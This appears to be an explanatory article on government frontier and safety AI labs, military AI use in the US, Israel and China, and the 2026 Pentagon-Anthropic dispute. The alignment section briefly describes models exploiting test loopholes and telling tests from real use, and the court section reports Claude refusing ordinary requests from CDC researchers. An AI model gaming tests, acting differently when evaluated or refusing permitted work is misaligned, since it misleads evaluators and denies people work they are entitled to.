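# Should governments build AI labs? Frontier labs, safety research labs and what states already run

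## What a government AI lab is and what forms it can take

A government AI laboratory is a state-controlled research organisation that works on artificial intelligence. The term can mean either of two kinds of institution. A government frontier lab trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out many other tasks. A government safety lab studies and tests such models but does not try to build them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are safety labs.

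Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading models today. No government has publicly shown a model of its own at that level.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. To train the network, developers give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is usually a stretch of text and the right answer is the next piece of it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network has learned patterns that nobody programmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of image models, in which the first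 layers may learn to detect edges and deeper layers combine the edges into faces or objects.

Developers call this process a training run. It uses data and compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. In practice, compute means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them working. The largest runs probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of the same review.

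After the first long training run, developers train the model further to make it more useful, for instance at following instructions or solving problems in steps. This is called post-training. They can also let the model use more compute while it answers, so that it generates intermediate steps before giving a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to these two methods, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data. A state that bought one large computer for one large run would therefore still need spare computing power for the later stages, and people who know how to do them, to run a frontier lab. The report puts the cost of the compute, data and specialised labour needed to build a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

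A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the run. Some developers publish their weights, but they cannot recall them afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A frontier lab therefore always holds something worth stealing, while a safety lab can test a company's model over a remote connection without holding the weights.

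### Alignment and evaluation

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers choose the training examples and the measure of success, but not the internal rules the network learns, which researchers still understand poorly. A model may do well on the measure in a way its developers would dislike, such as by exploiting a loophole in the test.

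How serious this is remains disputed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see "no robust means to steer and control" the AI systems now in prospect, and they expect people to lose control by default once AI far surpasses them. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

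An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Testers might give an AI agent (a system that acts with little human help) some real software and count the security flaws it finds. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the flaws. Other results are inconclusive. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. Such results are hard to act on because they reflect the limits of the test as much as the model's abilities.

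The same review describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could cause testers to miss a dangerous capability. A fixed set of tests is therefore not enough, and much of a safety lab's work is research into how to test. Evaluation also does not change how a model behaves. That requires alignment work, either in the safety lab or at the company.

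### Two decisions that people often confuse

Someone who thinks the state should build frontier models need not think it should research their safety, and vice versa.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking only about building AI when he said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.) He added that he did not think this was very likely on the current path. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project to build AGI. They do want more public attention to safety, since they pose some 400 research questions on preventing catastrophe to the US national security community and AI governance researchers.

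Frontier labs and safety labs are easy to confuse because safety is often given as a reason for building frontier models. Even Barnett and Scher, who rate a single national project's risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high, say it would let safeguards be imposed centrally and limit how many actors have dangerous capabilities. Those benefits, if real, are an argument for a frontier lab, but the case for a safety lab doesn't depend on them, because a safety lab can be worth having whoever builds the models.

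### What a state can do, from customer to sole builder

A government can take several roles in AI without owning a laboratory. The least involved is customer. The US Department of Defense buys AI from private firms, though its public dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 led Futurism to suggest that Washington had gone from asking to taking. A government can also regulate firms, whether or not it buys from them. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) gives the example of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems and lets people harmed by them claim compensation without proving fault.

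A state can also own part of a company as a shareholder. The US government bought 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, one of 43 deals for shares or rights to shares counted in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Among AI developers, OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5% government stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants public stakes of 50% in the big AI companies. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* takes the Sanders plan seriously and asks whether the firms might become something like utilities. The rights attached to the shares matter more than the size of the stake, because a government with half the votes could decide what a company builds, while a small stake without votes brings in little besides money.

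Kalash argues that a government that profits from an AI company may be slow to investigate it, and that no state can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without strictly separating the offices responsible. States do combine these roles, however. Soft nationalisation is state control through contracts, orders, licences or shares, without full ownership.

A state can fund its own technical work through a safety lab, such as UK AISI or CAISI, and leave building frontier models to companies. A state that goes further can build AI itself, alongside companies and without restricting them. Swiss public universities did this on a modest scale with Apertus, an openly released language model, and the US Genesis Mission is to build AI for science around the Department of Energy's laboratories.

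A government that is the sole builder runs a centralised project, which does all of a country's or alliance's frontier AI development under state control. Barnett and Scher analyse a proposed version, the "US National Project", which they draw from writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. One of their open questions is how such a project could bring in other developers, at home and abroad. A government could found a frontier lab with money and staff, but to become the only builder it must also absorb the existing companies or stop them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for taking the companies over outright and likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs.

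### The legal forms of a public lab

A state that decides to own either kind of lab must also choose its legal form, which determines who employs the researchers, where the money comes from and who can end the work.

| Form | Who hires | Who pays | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned and government-run | The ministry or agency, under public-service rules | The legislature, through the ministry's budget | The responsible minister, or the legislature by cutting the money |
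| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The contractor | The government, including the contractor's fee | The government, which can also replace the contractor and keep the lab |
| Federally funded research centre (US) | The organisation that runs the centre | Federal agencies, almost entirely | The sponsoring agency, or Congress by cutting the money |
| Agency with its own statute | The agency, within the limits of its statute | The legislature | The legislature, or a minister where the statute allows it |
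| Multinational body | The body itself | The member states | The member states together |

CAISI, inside the Department of Commerce, and UK AISI, inside the British science ministry, belong in the first row. A minister can often create such a unit quickly because it doesn't need a new law, but a successor can also quickly rename or close it. The usual complaint about this form is its pay. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for the US Congress, traces contractor-run research to the Second World War and to a belief, still common, that inflexible government makes scientists hard to recruit and keep. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors.

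The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, use contractors partly for this reason. In July 2026, a Honeywell subsidiary ran Sandia and partnerships that included the University of California ran the other two, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). Los Alamos had about 12,000 workers when its contract last changed hands in 2018, and the vast majority worked for the contractor, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported. The government keeps control through money and inspection. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), assesses the Los Alamos operator each year against a written plan, and the operator's fee depends partly on its performance. NNSA's *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) is one of these assessments.

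Replacing a contractor can change less than expected. The Department of Energy gave Los Alamos a new operator in 2018 after health and safety failures, but the University of California was part of both the old and new management. According to Gallo, the department had conceded in 2009 that most new contractors had not outperformed the old ones. Contractors also face bureaucracy. Three think tanks complained in 2013 that hundreds of federal employees at the sites were second-guessing routine decisions. There were reasons for this supervision. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. A contractor-run AI lab could probably pay researchers more than a ministry can, but they would likely still face bureaucracy.

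A federally funded research and development centre is a status in US procurement rules that partly overlaps with the contractor-operated form. The weapons laboratories have the status. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee lacks it, although a contractor also runs that plant on a government site, while Project Air Force, a study centre at the RAND Corporation, has it. The 41 US centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 98.4% of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Their contracts run for up to five years and agencies often renew them; RAND has run its Air Force centre since 1946. A centre can lose the status, as one for the federal courts did in 2021. Centres that keep it still depend on their sponsors, and research spending at the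 Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA sponsors, fell by $366 million in a single year.

The conditions for this status fit a safety lab better than a frontier lab. A centre may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data. In return, it must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, and it must not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. A body that tests companies' unreleased models needs much the same access and restrictions. But the sponsoring agency must also show that neither the government nor the private sector can already meet the need as effectively. That would be hard to show for a frontier lab while companies train the best models, unless the agency could point to something the companies will not build or cannot be trusted with. Every year since 1993, Congress has also forbidden the Defense Department to establish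 new centres.

An agency with its own statute is more secure. Congress created NASA by law in 1958, and the British Parliament did the same for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022, with a clause that prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A statute can also fix the agency's mission and exempt it from ordinary pay rules. But statutes take time to pass and to amend, which is a real drawback in a field where training methods have shifted within a year or two. An agency of this kind can also sponsor a lab that takes another form. NASA, for example, sponsors the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a federally funded centre run by a university.

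CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a multinational body. European states founded it by treaty in 1954. Its members fund it in shares that reflect national income and govern it through a council of their delegates. A member can withdraw but cannot close it alone. A frontier lab built on this model would spread the cost among its members, and no one government would formally control it. However, the chips and the weights would still have to be in some country, and that country's police could seize them before the council met.

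## AI that governments already use in defence and logistics

Armed forces have used AI for more than thirty years, mostly to plan transport, keep equipment running and find targets. No government has publicly run a frontier lab, so these programmes are the nearest evidence of how well a state might run one. Most of the public evidence is American. Auditors have publicly examined the logistics programmes, but the results of AI targeting are mostly secret.

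### Planning tools from DART to Thunderforge

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US military took about seven months to move roughly half a million people to the region, along with 6.1 million tons of fuel and 3.7 million tons of dry cargo, according to its transport command, USTRANSCOM. Planners listed what would travel, in what order and by what date, then checked whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it all. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) cut this check from four days to hours, according to Fikes and Garvey's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), a history of research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

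Unlike today's neural networks, DART combined databases with analysis routines that drew on human expertise, and it tested plans that people had written. Staff of three outside organisations (BBN, SRA and MITRE) wrote the system's final description for DARPA (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, 1992). DARPA paid for the work and found the military users.

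DART is best known for the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) said that DART had "reportedly" more than offset 30 years of DARPA's AI research spending, but gave no calculation. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), which introduced the proceedings of the programme that had produced DART, cited that assessment for the larger claim that DART had repaid all US government investment in AI research. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the original claim to DARPA, and later accounts name Victor Reis, a former director of the agency. The claim therefore seems to have come from DARPA, whose budget it helped to justify.

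A rough estimate of how much DART would have had to save can start from the Pentagon's spending on AI research, which the Commerce Department put at about $125 million a year in the early 1990s. Thirty years at that rate would come to $3.75 billion, which is too high because the early budgets were much smaller. Project MAC, a DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI. But DARPA also planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing Initiative it announced in 1983, though not all of that was for AI. If the total was around $1 billion, DART would have had to save about $270 for every ton of dry cargo in the whole deployment. The Commerce Department describes DART as scheduling only the movement from Europe, so the saving per ton it handled would have had to be larger.

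The deployment also had problems that DART did not prevent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in *Desert Shield/Storm* that deliveries lagged behind what commanders required. The transport command had more than six months to fix its early problems before fighting started. DART saved planners days of work, according to good evidence, but no public evidence shows that it paid for 30 years of research. It may have repaid the $66 million that Tate gives as the cost of the whole planning programme from 1989 to 1998, but that is also a guess.

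Later DARPA planning programmes were more ambitious and mostly less successful. One that started in 1996 aimed to cut the time needed to respond to a new air mission from days to hours or minutes. Demonstrations suggested this was feasible, but the Air Force would have had to modify or replace existing systems to use the results, most of which never entered service. JAGUAR, a follow-up started in 2003, did not enter service either, because it did not match the systems the Air Force was using.

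The tools that people did use left more of the decision to the user. Carnegie Mellon University's Barrel Allocator scheduled aircraft and crews for the Air Force. Requests usually outnumbered aircraft, so a planner who knew that one request could wait would relax that constraint and let the software find a new schedule. Fikes and Garvey report both the failures and the successes in a history that mostly praises DARPA, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

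Thunderforge is a current attempt to use AI for military planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the project, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop (2025). Scale AI supplies AI agents, Microsoft supplies a language model, and Anduril supplies software that combines data from drones and other sensors. The first users are the US military commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is meant to help them plan campaigns, allocate resources across a region and simulate battles, according to Defense One (2025).

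The Pentagon did not disclose the contract's value, and there is no public evaluation. Measuring the benefit will also be harder than it was with DART. Planners can check whether a transport plan fits the available ships, but there's no similar check for a campaign plan that a language model helped to write. Using the model could save planners a lot of time but produce a worse plan.

### Maintenance and supply forecasts

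Predictive maintenance means using sensor data to replace a part when it is likely to fail soon, instead of waiting for it to break or replacing it on a fixed schedule. Private companies often use this method already. The US military spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems, according to GAO, so a 1% saving would be worth nearly $900 million a year.

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had made limited progress until recently. The services had started pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. According to Defense News (2022), the GAO auditors blamed weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little support from mechanics.

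The Air Force chose the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance partly because the people responsible for maintaining them had argued for it, according to Naval Technology. It had no service-wide approach. GAO made 16 recommendations to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, asking them to plan how they would adopt the method and to assess how well it worked. The services mostly failed to act on the forecasts they had, so it is hard to blame the technology for this record, and better forecasts from a government lab would not have solved the problem.

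The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with fuel, clothing, medicine and spare parts, also uses AI. In March 2025 it had more than 55 models in production, testing or use, according to its own news service (Reece, 2025, *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*). Some of them forecast demand or look for suppliers that might fail to deliver. The agency was also exploring more than 200 other uses.

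These counts do not show how many models affect what the Defense Logistics Agency buys. According to a paper on planning that the agency also published, its current forecasts rely solely on past demand. That is a serious weakness in a war, when demand can change faster than the records. Both accounts could be true if most of the new models are still in testing. The agency has announced further investment in demand and supply forecasting, but neither account includes the comparison of new and old forecasts that would settle the matter.

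### How Project Maven turns imagery into a target

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main industry partner.

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the software platform through which soldiers use Maven's AI. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It is based partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so some of what follows is Palantir's description of its own product.

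The US command for the Middle East connected the platform to 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models, which are neural networks trained on images, search the video and pictures for objects such as vehicles. When a model finds a possible target, the platform draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen, and an analyst checks the label. A correct label identifies the object but does not establish whether attacking it would be lawful or useful.

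The platform next puts the detection on a map with information from other sources, including the positions of friendly forces and civilians. If a user selects the object as a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them based on time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user compares the options, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

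Analysts can also use language models, a more recent addition, to ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. Former officials have also described using them to interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. These interpretations and suggestions are harder to check than a box drawn around a truck in an image, because there is no picture to compare them with.

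The best public measurement comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain, even if the comparison is rough. But the exercises measured speed and staffing. They didn't show how often the system mislabels objects in war, when the enemy is trying to hide, or how often tired analysts accept a wrong label.

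The Pentagon has since made Maven a long-term commitment. Palantir's contract ceiling for the project passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the platform had more than 20,000 users. Every US regional command uses the system, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO allies use it too. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", an approved programme with its own place in the budget. His memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, promised stable funding. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, described the move as locking in long-term use of Palantir's technology.

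Feinberg also moved responsibility for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The change of status was due by the end of September 2026, according to heise online's *Palantir*. For the following financial year, the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

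### What is known about AI in the strikes of 2026

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran in 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as CSIS thinks would have been possible before. The public evidence for this and related claims varies a lot.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used Maven in the Iran war | CSIS and several news outlets | Well supported |
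| Maven made ten times as many strikes possible | CSIS's comparison with earlier capacity | Plausible, but no public data separate Maven's part |
| US forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Iran | Press reports; Claude had powered Maven's language tools | Reported |
| US forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in early 2026 | Press reports about an unspecified Palantir system | Reported; Claude's task is unknown |
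| Language models make targeting five times faster | One anonymous official, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson | Unverified |
| How many targets AI proposed first, how many labels were wrong, and how long people reviewed each one | None | Not public |

The main dispute is whether the faster process is careful enough. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, because analysts spend less time collecting data and more time thinking about it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, has said that collecting data used to take 97% of the time. This argument is strong if commanders keep the number of strikes the same. But they can use the time saved to strike more targets, and then each target may get no more attention than before.

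A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many teams work at once and militaries prepare lists of fixed targets long before a war. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits the number of strikes, with or without AI. Outsiders would need the error rate, the review times and the share of targets that nobody had identified beforehand to judge the system, and all of these are classified.

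### The 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil

Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts pay the companies to adapt their models to military work, and the companies keep the models.

The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic alone for classified work. This became a problem in early 2026, when they fell out over limits on how the military could use Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said afterwards that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding another model to its protected networks took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. A government lab would in theory avoid this dependence, but the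 Pentagon could also have reduced it by preparing a second supplier earlier.

GenAI.mil is a separate platform for everyday work, such as writing job descriptions and summarising documents. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. More than a million people had used it within about two months, and five of the six military branches had made it their standard AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. DefenseScoop noted in April 2026 that early users had mixed reactions.

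Michael put the total at 1.5 million in June, compared with 80,000 AI users in December, DefenseScoop reported. By September it was 1.7 million, more than half of a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

These are probably counts of everyone who has used the platform at least once. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* presents the June figure as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with the number of prompts. In May the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person since December, or roughly two a week. Some people surely use it every day, but the average is too low for most of them to do so. None of these figures measures how much time the platform saves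 or how many mistakes its users miss.

Access to more than one model also took longer than the announcements suggested. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT would join the platform. Service members got access to ChatGPT and xAI's model, Grok, only at the end of August. This access was for unclassified office work, so changing suppliers on classified networks could take longer.

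The Pentagon mostly hosts companies' language models, which means the models run on computers cleared for government data. Journalists often call these products military versions of ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, which can give the impression that the Pentagon makes its own models. The Air Force and the Army earlier built their own chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, around models that others had trained. Hosting requires secure computers and people who can connect a model to military databases, but not the compute or research staff needed to train one. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has trained a frontier model from scratch, though it could be training smaller models in secret.

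### Military AI outside the United States

Israel's military has built more of its AI itself. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that an intelligence system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report, by Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the army had found errors in about 10% of a sample and used the lists anyway, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' account is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it against the military's records.

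The Guardian and +972 reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, was also training a language model on a large collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. If this is right, a state has trained a military language model with data that no company could have obtained. The model would still be specialised, and there is no public evidence that it competes with the best commercial ones.

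Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an openly released Meta model for military use. They called the result ChatBIT and described it as useful for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. It is unclear whether the army ever used it. The researchers could download the model's weights and train them further on military text, without Meta's permission or the money for a large training run. A state can therefore get a usable military model for much less than a frontier lab would cost, though it will usually start from a model that is behind the best closed ones.

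### The state as buyer, integrator and builder

The US government has a strong record of paying others to do AI research. The Commerce Department estimated in 1994 that the federal government had funded 75% of American AI research since 1989, with over 80% of that money coming from the Pentagon. It credited more than 30 years of this support with much of the country's lead in the field. Universities and companies did the research in roughly equal shares. For the first decade or so, DARPA funded the main university groups with few specific objectives, which gave them time to fail.

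The Pentagon can buy and deploy AI quickly when a product already exists. It gave over a million people access to a commercial model in about two months. It has been worse at keeping alternatives ready and at finding out whether what it bought works, and error counts are harder to publish than user numbers.

Integration has been harder because of old systems, separate budgets and people with other priorities. Maven is the best counterexample, but a contractor did most of the integration while the government kept paying for nine years. Maven is also only one part of a larger plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the US services. GAO reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. The services were duplicating each other's work, and restrictive rules made it harder to share data. A frontier lab might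 avoid some of these problems by starting with new computers and a single task, but it would face them as soon as the armed forces tried to use its models.

There is much less evidence about the state as a builder. The Strategic Computing Initiative is sometimes cited as a warning. DARPA promised machine intelligence within ten years, to be shown in a pilot's assistant, a self-driving land vehicle and a naval battle-management system. According to War on the Rocks, the programme was popular with a Reagan administration that hoped for military breakthroughs and a stronger technology industry, but it did not produce machine intelligence. Here too, contractors and universities did much of the work, and nobody then knew how to build what DARPA wanted. The programme's failure is better evidence about politicians' promises than about whether government employees could train a model today, now that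 companies have shown that the method works.

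## How governments control AI companies without running a lab

A government can influence frontier AI by putting pressure on the companies that build it. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins this way, through shares, subsidies, contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition is broad enough to cover most makers of fighter jets. The decision about whether to build a lab depends more on what each kind of pressure can achieve. In 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off a company or take a model offline within hours. It had much less success making companies do things they didn't want to do, and a government lab might do those things instead.

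### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

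The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception, and no commander would want to depend on that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, makes a similar point about the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have removed the uncertainty by changing suppliers, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, repeatedly offered to help it do so.

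On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to supply a model?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept defence orders they can fill and to put them ahead of other customers' orders. Donald Trump used the Act in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and their safety test results. Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025.

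The Act is easier to apply to a factory than to an AI company. The government could probably use it to order more of a service Anthropic already sold, but the Pentagon wanted Claude on terms Anthropic did not offer. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have agreed.

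An order to retrain a model would be even harder to defend, because it would demand a new product. It would also depend on the skill and goodwill of the researchers who had objected. They could do the work badly, and the Pentagon might struggle to tell. This is one of the better reasons for a state to want its own staff who can train models, though it would need to find people willing to do it.

### The order of 27 February and the supply-chain label

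Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter a day later. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael was still negotiating, and emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

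Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the different results mainly to a difference in wording.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
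| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Was the label a punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law that Hegseth cited did not let him ban contractors from all business with the company. Her order blocks the wider ban and Trump's instruction to the agencies that had acted on it. It does not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies may still end their contracts lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

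The D.C. Circuit was more deferential throughout. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September the majority accepted that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result. Part of the evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

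A better argument for the label is that nobody can fully predict what a language model will do, but that reasoning would also require the Pentagon to exclude the models it adopted in Claude's place. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had raised this unpredictability at a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining difference is that Anthropic refused a contract term.

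The ruling could therefore matter to many other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies that restrict how their products are used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company could get the same label for refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection. In late 2026, the government restricted a more conventional target, the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes those restrictions as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important.

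On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. In the meantime the Pentagon can direct its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work.

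### What the pressure on Anthropic achieved

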